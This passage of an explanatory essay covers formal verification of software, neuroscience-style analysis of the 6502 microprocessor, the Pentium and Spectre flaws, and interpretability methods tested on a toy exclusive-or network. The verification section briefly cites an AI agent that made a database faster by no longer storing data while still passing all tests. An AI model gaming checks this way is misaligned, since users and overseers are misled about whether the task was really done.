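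We can check that such a routine works without knowing why AlphaDev chose a particular instruction. If the routine only compares and moves items, its behavior depends only on their order. Five items have 541 orders, including ties, so a routine that passes a test for each order will sort any five items. As with comparator networks, the tests are enough because we can read the instructions and see that they only compare and move items.

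A routine found by a machine can be correct before anyone has explained why, though people can sometimes work out the reason afterwards. In one case, the standard routine found the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step had already guaranteed that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev's routine saved an instruction by finding only the smaller of A and B.

### How much cheaper has proof become?

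Until recently, few programs justified the work of a formal proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, which translates C into machine code, are eight times as long as the program. Users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, often have to supply loop invariants themselves, so its developers proposed a tool that uses language models to add them.

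*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal proof into mainstream software engineering. Within a year, people were attempting proofs on a scale that would have been impractical by hand. *Lean Squad* (Syme, April 2026) described an automated workflow that produced over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The workflow used Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

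In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover 239 entry points that programmers had previously tested with random inputs, an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. The proofs are long, but no person has to write them.

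They also establish much less than the proof of seL4, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Claude proved that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), so a program that does nothing would also pass.

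Google DeepMind went further in November with Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that Signal's core code keeps certain security guarantees, such as protecting past messages if someone later steals a key. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the guarantees and the processor. People can leave the proof to the checker, but a mistake in those descriptions could make the result worthless.

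Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that deciding what to prove has become the bottleneck. In one of their examples, an AI system translated into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, and received essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

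A program can also fail in code that its proof doesn't cover. In a test reported on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent attacked a data compression program whose core functions had a Lean proof. In 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It found one in the software that runs all Lean programs, and another bug in a part of the compression program that nobody had tried to prove correct.

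### Is a proof an explanation?

The table of 16 inputs proves that the four-wire network sorts, but a reader could check every entry without seeing why. The first two comparators find the smaller and larger value of each pair. Comparator (1,3) then compares the two smaller values and puts the smallest of all on wire 1. Comparator (2,4) compares the two larger values and puts the largest of all on wire 4, and (2,3) puts the middle two in order. From this explanation we can also predict that without the last comparator only the middle two values can be out of order, which the table confirms.

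The invariant for insertion sort is the main step of the proof, and it is also a good description of what the program is doing halfway through. This may be why people tend to assume that a proof and an explanation go together.

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks, said "I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does", but he was more confident in it than in any other proof. Another mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, has since outlined the argument, so people know something about its overall plan.

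De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call this a proof, because they hold that a proof has to give people insight. That requirement seems too strict, since the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone has gained insight from the 17.4 million lines. But they are right that something is missing. A mathematician who understands why an argument works can adapt it to other problems, and a programmer who understands insertion sort can predict the effect of a change to the code, but a certificate of correctness doesn't help with either.

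Checking can also lead to understanding. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about one of his theorems, challenged others to check the proof in Lean. Johan Commelin's team confirmed it with only minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it (Lean, 2026). They used Lean to check whether each simplification still worked.

### What would a language model have to satisfy?

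Proving that a program is correct requires a definition of "correct". For sorting, the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input, and people agreed on these two conditions without looking at any particular program. The same definition applies to a small network trained to sort, but there is no equivalent for a network trained on ordinary text.

A language model's training objective only ranks networks by how well they predict text, and doesn't define a point at which one becomes correct. We can't require the right probabilities after every prompt either, because no formula gives the right probability of "green" after "My sister's favourite colour is". We could instead require the answers to be true and helpful, but then we would need a formal definition of truth and helpfulness that covers every possible request.

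Ordinary software has this problem too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, while a good seat depends on guidelines, taste and what customers want. Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Leaving out a property can have serious consequences. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed all the tests.

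Properties that follow from a language model's design, such as later words having no effect on earlier ones, are easy to prove. But they also hold for random weights, so we learn nothing from them about what training has added. To prove a more interesting property, such as that the model never explains how to make a nerve agent, we would have to define exactly which texts are forbidden, including paraphrases, translations and hints.

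Without a specification, we can't prove that a language model is correct, but we may still be able to explain how it works. Someone who had never heard of exclusive-or could discover that one unit in the small network counts the ones, but they would have no specification for judging when they had explained enough.

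## How do we understand a CPU, and would measuring its transistors have been enough?

A programmer can understand insertion sort without thinking about the machine that runs it. The machine itself is harder to explain, and more like a neural network. A central processing unit, or CPU, is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, which it does by switching thousands or billions of transistors on and off. Yet engineers can explain how a CPU works in enough detail to build one.

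The MOS 6502, which went on sale in 1975, is small enough to serve as an example. It ran the Apple I and Apple II, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) recorded all 3,510 switching transistors of a simulated 6502 while it ran video games. They analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse brain recordings, and learned very little about how the chip works. To judge that result, we need to know what they could have found.

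### From a transistor to an adder

A transistor in the 6502 is a switch with three terminals. A high voltage on one terminal lets current flow between the other two. About a thousand other transistors on the chip work as "pull-ups", which keep the voltage on a wire high unless switches connect that wire to ground.

Suppose two switches sit one after the other between a wire and ground, and a high input voltage turns each one on. Current gets through only if both are on, so the wire's voltage is low only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0, the two switches compute NAND, short for "not and". Two switches side by side compute NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Engineers call such circuits logic gates, and they can build every other logical function from NAND gates alone. Exclusive-or, which needed a hidden layer in a neural network, takes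 four NAND gates.

Binary addition works like column addition at school. Each column adds one digit from each number, plus any carry from the column on its right. The circuit for one column is called a full adder, and it has only eight possible combinations of inputs.

| A | B | Carry in | Carry out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
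| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, so two exclusive-or gates in a row can compute it. The carry out is 1 when at least two inputs are 1. One equation covers all eight rows:

A + B + carry in = 2 × carry out + sum

Eight full adders in a row, each sending its carry to the next one on the left, can add two eight-bit numbers. This is how they add 92 and 45.

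| Value of column | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is 128 + 8 + 1 = 137, which is correct. To show that the row of adders works for every pair of numbers, multiply each column's equation by the value of the column and add up all eight. A carry out of one column counts double there, and the next column is worth twice as much, so every carry between columns appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves

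first number + second number + first carry in = result + 256 × last carry out

This argument covers all 131,072 possible inputs, counting the first carry as an input, using only the eight rows of the full adder's table. It holds whichever gates make up the full adder. As Jonas and Kording note, many students of electrical engineering know several ways to build the same module.

### From the adder to a program

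The adder belongs to the arithmetic logic unit, or ALU, which also performs logical operations such as AND. A few registers near it each store one byte (eight bits). The most important is the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. The rest of the chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch the registers and the ALU on or off. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the chip fetches the next instruction.

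Instructions are also numbers. The seven bytes 24, 169, 92, 105, 45, 133, 16 are a complete four-instruction program for the 6502. It clears the carry, puts 92 in the accumulator, adds 45 and stores the result at location 16 in memory. It has to clear the carry first because the 6502 always includes the carry left over from earlier work when it adds. Including the carry lets programmers add longer numbers one byte at a time.

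The 6502 has 56 kinds of instruction. A programmer who knows what each one does can write Space Invaders without seeing a circuit diagram. The programmer also decides what the bytes mean. The result 10001001 is 137 if the program uses bytes for the numbers from 0 to 255, and −119 if it follows the usual convention for negative numbers. In a game it might be a colour. The adder does the same thing in each case, so nobody could tell which meaning is right by measuring it.

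### Why engineers can ignore the layers below

The truth tables above contain only zeros and ones, but real voltages are never exact. In a common standard of that period, a chip had to keep its output below 0.4 volts for a 0, while the next chip had to treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A wire could therefore pick up 0.4 volts of interference and the next gate would still put out a clean signal. Each gate removes small errors before they can add up. If a signal went through 100 analogue amplifiers that were each 1% too strong, it would come out about 2.7 times as large as it should be.

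Similarly, a clock makes the chip wait until the signals have settled before the next step, so people can use the adder without knowing exactly when each gate inside it switches.

Clean signals allow fixed interfaces. An interface describes what a part does for the rest of the system, such as the table for the full adder or the list of instructions for the whole chip. Engineers can redesign a part as long as this description remains true. A later version of the 6502 used a different kind of circuit for its gates and still ran most of the old programs. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip can start the games even though it has no physical transistors.

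The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon looked for the same kind of structure in nature and society. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he defined a hierarchy as a system made up of subsystems that have their own subsystems, down to some lowest level. For example, cells form tissues, which form organs, and a book has chapters, paragraphs and sentences. Simon called such a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect one another only weakly. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes two consequences: in the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, the other parts affect it only through some overall total or average.

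Simon's example was heat in a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has cubicles at 20 and 40. The cubicles in each room soon reach the same temperature, 20 degrees in the first room and 30 in the second. Then both rooms drift slowly towards 25. We can predict the first stage in one room while ignoring the other room, and we need only the average temperature of each room to predict the second stage.

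The gates inside a chip's full adder affect the rest of the chip only through two output bits. As long as those bits are right and arrive in time, the adder's other details have no effect on the rest of the chip. Engineers worked hard to achieve this isolation, and they sometimes fail.

### Two failures

In 1994 a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, found that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Two other Pentium computers made the same mistake, but an older machine did not. Intel considered the problem trivial, since it affected only about one in nine billion values, but eventually had to offer every customer a replacement. This cost the company $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). The engineer Ken Shirriff studied the faulty chip under a microscope for that article.

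The Pentium divided faster than earlier chips because it could choose each digit of the answer from a rough estimate and correct it with the next one. In decimal, this is like writing 29 as 30 − 1. Let r be the current remainder divided by the divisor. At each step, the Pentium looked up a digit q in a table, choosing from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and continued with

new r = 4 × (r − q)

The method works only while r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If r is 2.6, the right digit is 2, and the new r is 2.4. But five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 instead of 2. With a 0, the new r is 10.4, and since no digit is larger than 2, later steps can't bring r back into range.

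Every transistor in the Pentium worked as its designers intended, but an error in the table used for division made the division instruction sometimes return wrong results. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries. Shirriff found that a mathematical error in the table's definition had left out 16, of which 11 never affected a result. The chip generates all 2,048 entries with a circuit of 112 rows, and a single row can fill in 64 entries, so the five bad entries in the table don't correspond to any particular place on the chip.

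Spectre, a security flaw disclosed in January 2018, is stranger because no instruction gives a wrong result. Modern processors often have to wait for memory, so they predict which way a program will go, carry on, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading that position. An attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then requests a position outside the list, where the program keeps a secret byte.

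Before the check is complete, the processor has read the secret, say 83, and used it to choose which of 256 memory locations to read next. When the check fails, the processor cancels both reads, but a copy of the contents of location 83 remains in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 locations and finds that location 83 is the quickest, which reveals that the secret is 83.

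The instruction set described the results of instructions but not how long they take, which was sensible for most purposes. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's article, the philosopher Paul Cilliers doubts that we can safely treat connections across a hierarchy as unimportant, because their effects are nonlinear and hard to predict. Spectre is a good example, because a timing difference of far less than a millionth of a second can reveal a password.

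Engineers understood CPUs well enough to find the cause of both failures, partly because they knew what each layer was supposed to do. But the failures show that an understanding of one layer always depends on the layers below behaving as assumed.

### Recording every transistor

Most of what people know about the 6502 comes from its designers, but someone could also try to learn how it works from the chip alone. The Visual6502 project dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the transistors connect. It used this wiring diagram to build a simulator that outputs the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

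Jonas and Kording studied the simulated chip as if it were a laboratory animal, with three games as its "behaviours": Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall. The simulator ran at 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with more than a million for the real chip. This was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up and ran without a player.

The purpose was to test the methods. *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas's page about the project, describes a circular problem in neuroscience, where researchers need the right data to test their methods of analysis but need tested methods to tell which data are right. With a chip, they could compare the results with the correct answer. A good method would lead towards the description that students of computer architecture learn, which covers the decoder, registers and ALU, what each of them does, and the smaller circuits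 inside them.

Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram, and they used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types according to their connections. One type stored bits in time with the clock, two types mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled how registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups make some sense, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording judged that they were still far from understanding the processor. They had no method for working out from the diagram what the circuits do.

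Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after a lesion, which is damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
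| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 transistors.) Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to general circuits such as adders, which any game can use.

Damage to a general circuit can affect just one game. Suppose a fault keeps the carry into the 128 column at 1. The sum 92 + 45 still comes to 137, because that carry was already 1, but 1 + 1 now comes to 130. The carry isn't specific to any game, but if one game needs only sums where it should be 1 before drawing its first picture, and another needs 1 + 1, only the second will fail.

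**Tuning curves.** Neuroscientists also look for cells that respond most to a certain stimulus, such as a line at a certain angle. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness. None of the five they displayed is directly connected with brightness, and the pattern probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

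**Correlations.** In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors switch independently did badly at predicting how often many of them switch on together. This can happen because a bit can be uncorrelated with each of two others that together determine it, as in exclusive-or, and a chip full of adders has many such combinations.

Electrodes and brain scanners often measure the combined activity of many neurons in one place. The average activity in small regions of the chip had rhythms that differed between regions and looked a lot like brain signals. Neuroscientists have taken such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate. In the chip, they are side effects of the computation, and we can learn little from them about where information goes.

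Granger causality tests whether the past activity of region X improves predictions of region Y beyond those made from Y's own past. It correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. In Donkey Kong only, it also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the chip's diagram could not have told which links were real.

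**A few underlying signals.** Finally, Jonas and Kording looked for six signals that together account for most of the activity across all the transistors. They chose six because that number gave the clearest results, and compared them with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. Some of the six matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but almost any processor has them, so finding them reveals little about how this one handles information. The researchers also recognised them because they already had the list of 25.

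So most of the analyses found something real, though usually mixed with something misleading. They missed the hierarchy because none of them tested for one. They related single transistors, or patches of chip, to each other or to a picture on a screen many layers above. No analysis produced a description like "these transistors form a full adder", let alone the adder's equation.

### Could better experiments have worked?

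A blog post about the experiment, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (2017), objects that games are the wrong behaviours to study. It calls damaging a transistor and watching the game "a mismatch between abstraction layers", because the chip's job is to carry out instructions and Donkey Kong is just one of the many programs it can run. It would be better to test which transistors the chip needs to add, compare or store numbers.

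This is a good objection, and Jonas and Kording raise much of it themselves. They write that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been doing the same arithmetic at every step. With the faulty carry above, someone who tested only additions would see that wrong answers are always 128 too high or too low, which points to one column of the adder. Jonas and Kording reply that neuroscientists can't do this, because it is extremely hard to find a task that uses only one kind of computation in a brain. That defends the comparison with neuroscience, but it also makes the experiment weaker evidence against using lesions to study systems where people can choose the task.

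Tyler Benster of Stanford would go further and control the inputs of small groups of parts. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests starting with one transistor, then a handful that form a gate, then a circuit such as an adder. Eight trials would show a full adder's output for every possible input. It is hard to know which transistors to group, because there are over seven billion ways to choose three of the 3,510. A wiring diagram rules out most of these combinations, as does knowing what a gate usually looks like. But Benster admits that nobody knows what the equivalent modules of a brain are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy of them.

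Outsiders can work out how part of a chip works, as they did with the Pentium. Shirriff traced the transistors of the division circuit under the microscope, derived an equation for each row and calculated the table from the equations. According to Shirriff's article, the engineer Tim Coe had already worked out the Pentium's division algorithm and the cause of the bug in 1994, just by studying divisions that had gone wrong.

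Jonas and Kording had recordings of every transistor. Coe had none, but he had designed circuits for this kind of arithmetic and knew what algorithms a chip might plausibly use, so he only needed the wrong answers to work out which one it used. For their experiment, Jonas and Kording had to pretend not to know that their chip contains adders. They likewise say that if they had known, they could have searched for them. More measurements of the same kind would not have made up for not knowing what to look for.

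*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* examines the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that a fruit fly uses to keep track of the direction it is facing. The paper worked out the effective structure of the wiring, then searched for connection strengths that would make it behave as a "ring attractor", in which a patch of activity moves round a ring like the needle of a compass. It warns that simulating a circuit does not amount to understanding its principle. Finding such strengths shows that the wiring can work this way, but showing that the fly's own connections have them requires separate evidence.

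### Brains and trained networks are not chips

When Jonas first presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A chip can run any number of programs without changing its hardware, but in a brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail.

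*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, attributes the difference to how the systems came about. Engineers deliberately separated the levels of a computer so that people who write games need not think about transistors, which is also why it makes little sense to compare a transistor with what happens on the screen. A brain develops and learns through small changes that must keep the whole animal working, and nobody separates its levels. Gradient descent also changes a network gradually. The essay suggests that systems formed this way have closer links between single parts and the outside world, which makes those parts easier to interpret.

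Neuroscience gives this argument some support. Researchers have found neurons that respond to pictures of one actress, Jennifer Aniston, and have erased specific memories in animals. Surgeons can trigger vivid experiences with tiny electric currents. According to the blog post on lesions, damage to a particular region of the brain very often causes the loss of a particular ability. Trained networks, too, have far more parts that people can interpret than a microprocessor does, according to the essay.

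The neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 6502 also had transistors that were strongly tuned to a certain brightness. The memory experiments are better evidence, because researchers who correctly predict what an intervention will do know at least one thing about causes, even if they don't know how the brain stores or retrieves a memory. Jonas and Kording consider locating a function only the first step towards understanding it, and the essay agrees that nobody has yet explained brains or language models the way people can explain a processor.

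When critics called the chip a bad analogy for the brain, Kording answered that the experiment tested the field's methods and was never about brains. He told Penn Medicine that those methods should be "good enough to at least work on a pretty simple microprocessor". That standard is too strict, because a method that relies on a close link between parts and behaviour could fail on a chip, which lacks that link, and still work on a brain. But its users would then need some reason to think the link exists in brains, and a plausible tuning curve isn't enough, since the chip produced those too.

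Systems that nobody designed may also have a hierarchy. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, the watch that Tempus is working on falls apart completely. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, so he loses only the group he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they can build on stable parts, so we should expect hierarchies in living things. The story doesn't carry over easily to gradient descent, which starts with all the weights in place and adjusts them together. We don't yet know how far training divides a language model into separate parts.

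### A network has no diagram to check against

Someone studying a neural network can record everything and change any part, as Jonas and Kording could. They can also choose the inputs, which answers the main objection to the games. They normally work at a more sensible level too, since researchers who disable parts of a language model switch off units in the network rather than transistors in the computer. A reader of the 2017 blog post pointed out that if a computer runs a network that recognises cats, damage to one transistor may affect every simulated neuron, rather like removing a gene from every cell in a brain.

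*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that research on neural networks repeats the mistake made with the 6502. It describes probes, attention maps and activation patching as "correlation maps" laid over systems whose underlying design nobody has specified. This is inaccurate for activation patching, in which researchers change an activation and observe the effect. But forcing a transistor on is also an intervention, and it produced the "Donkey Kong transistors". An intervention can show that a part matters for some result and still leave us wrong about what the part does.

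The larger difference is that a network has no equivalent of the 6502's block diagram. Jonas and Kording remark in the 2016 preprint of their paper that we know the chip's modules are meaningful "because the designers told us so". That knowledge let them dismiss the tuning curves and spot the false arrows between regions. Engineers have a diagram of a transformer, but in Olah's comparison it describes only the processor, and the program is in the weights, which nobody designed.

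Networks also lack the clean 0s and 1s that make a chip's layers easy to separate. (A CPU's layers of abstraction are different descriptions of the same thing, whereas a neural network's layers are successive steps of one calculation.) If the inputs to exclusive-or are 0.9 and 0.9, a logic gate treats both as 1 and outputs 0. The counting network outputs 1.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, an error twice as large as the error in each input. Training may produce units that remove small errors, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. So a description that is nearly right for one layer of a network may be quite wrong about the output many layers later.

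Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings people already know, which we can do on a very small scale with the counting network. Suppose a researcher looks for the important hidden unit by correlating each one with the output over the four inputs. The activations of h₁ are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their correlation is zero. The other unit, h₂, correlates negatively with the output. The researcher would pick h₂ and ignore h₁, even though h₁ counts the ones and the output could never be 1 without it. We can catch this mistake because we know how the network works. A researcher using the same method on a language model could make the same mistake and would need some other way to notice it.

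## When does a measurement of activations explain a mechanism?

Correlation picked out the wrong unit in the counting network because it measures how closely a unit follows the output, not what the unit contributes to it. Better methods include training small models to predict things from the activations, switching units off, copying activations from one run into another, and comparing the whole network with a hypothesised algorithm. *Unboxing the Black Box* separates methods that only observe a network from those that change something in it. Methods that change something catch many mistakes that observation allows, but all of these methods can mislead us, even about a network with three hidden units.

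Suppose the counting network, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, has an extra unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an outgoing weight of 0:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new unit copies the first input, and nothing it does can affect the output.

### Predicting a property from the activations

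A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum with a cutoff, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. We could use one to find out whether the hidden layer contains the value of x₁. With only h₁ and h₂, the probe can get at most three of the four rows right, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same two activations. With h₃, it gets all four right.

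So the hidden layer contains x₁, but the network doesn't use x₁ as a separate quantity, since the output would be the same if h₃ were stuck at 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes found information that the model didn't need for its task.

A probe can also do part of the computation itself. Here is a hidden layer with arbitrary weights, which nobody has trained to do anything:

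g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

g₂ = ReLU(3x₂ − x₁)

The sum 3g₁ + g₂ is 0, 3, 3 and 2 for the four rows of the table, so a probe that uses this sum with a cutoff of 2.5 predicts exclusive-or perfectly. No weighted sum of the inputs could do that with any cutoff, so the layer helps by spreading out the four cases. But the layer alone doesn't compute exclusive-or, because the probe performs the last step.

### Switching units off

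Ablation tests whether the network uses a unit. Deleting h₃ changes none of the four outputs, so the network does not use h₃ to compute them, which the probe could not show. Deleting h₂ leaves the plain counter described earlier.

To turn h₁ off, the researcher has to replace its activation with some number, and both 0 and its average over the four inputs are reasonable choices. Replacing it with 0 gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and −2, which suggests that the network needs h₁ to output a 1 at all. But if we use the average, which is 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the network still outputs a 1, even for (0, 0).

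Ablation can also miss parts that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input, X. Two units both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting one unit changes nothing, so only deleting both reveals that the output depends on them. Researchers have seen language models compensate for deleted parts in a similar way, which they call the hydra effect. The lesions on the 6502 caused the opposite error, making general-purpose transistors look specific to one game.

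### Copying an activation from another run

In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with its value on a different input, which avoids choosing an arbitrary number. For example, h₂ is 1 when the input is (1, 1). If we run the network on (1, 0) but set h₂ to 1, the output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1.

No normal input produces −1. The unit h₂ is 1 only when h₁ is 2, so the patch combines individually realistic activations into a state that the network never reaches by itself.

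This can make the result hard to interpret. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the output by 1. Patching h₂ alone lowers it by 2, and patching h₁ alone raises it by 1. A researcher who scored each unit by how much of the change it reproduces would give h₂ 200% and h₁ −100%. These percentages are correct, but they can't be read as shares of responsibility, and the −100% doesn't mean that h₁ interferes with the computation.

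The same patch is more informative if the researcher predicts the result first. A researcher who thinks that h₂ switches the output off would expect 0, while one who thinks that the network subtracts two would expect −1. The actual output is −1, so only the second prediction is right.

### Testing a whole algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a framework that extends this idea from one unit to a complete explanation. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

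Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They choose two inputs, a base b and a source s. Suppose the hypothesis matches a variable V in the algorithm A to a group of units H in the network N. They run the network on b, but give H the activations that it has on s. They also run the algorithm on b, but give V the value that it has on s. The hypothesis predicts that

N(b; H ← H(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))

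The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs (b, s) for which the two sides agree:

accuracy = number of pairs that agree / number of pairs

With four inputs, the exclusive-or network has 16 such pairs for each variable. Here are three hypotheses about how it works:

1. It counts the ones, separately checks whether both inputs are 1, and subtracts two if they are.
2. It counts the ones, then checks whether the count is two, and subtracts two if it is.
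3. It computes "at least one input is 1" (OR) and "both inputs are 1" (AND), and outputs 1 if only OR is true.

All three give the right answer for every normal input. In each, h₁ stands for the count or for OR, and h₂ stands for the check or for AND.

| Hypothesis | Pairs that agree when swapping h₁ | Pairs that agree when swapping h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Count and check separately | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
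| Count, then check the count | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| OR but not AND | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

We can test whether the network checks its own count by taking (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swapping h₁. The count is now 2, but h₂ is still 0, so the network outputs 2. If it subtracted two based on its count, it would output 0, so that explanation fails. Our original explanation, "count the ones; subtract two if there are two", didn't specify which of these the network does, but interchange interventions distinguish them.

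The OR hypothesis fails less clearly. It is wrong on swaps like the one that produced −1, where it predicts 0, but researchers seldom demand the exact number. Sutter and colleagues, for instance, take whichever answer the network scores highest. If we count any output above ½ as 1 and anything else as 0, the OR hypothesis agrees with the network on all 32 swaps, and so does the hypothesis that it counts and checks separately. These are two different algorithms, and we can only choose between them by looking at the exact outputs.

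A larger problem appears when the variables don't correspond to individual units. Researchers then train a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap values there, and convert the result back. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, a false hypothesis can pass the test.

The output layer of our network doesn't use h₃, and without h₃ it can't tell (0, 1) from (1, 0). So it is false that the hidden layer passes on x₁ and x₂ separately and the output layer compares them. But h₃ makes the activations different for all four inputs, so a map can work like a lookup table. To put x₁ = 1 into a run on (0, 1), the map replaces the activations of all three hidden units with those for (1, 1). The network then outputs 0, as the false hypothesis predicts. All 16 swaps of x₁ match the hypothesis's predictions, because the map supplies whatever activations will produce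 the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map gives perfect agreement. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough units in the right order for the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of text. Without h₃, our network would not meet the first condition.

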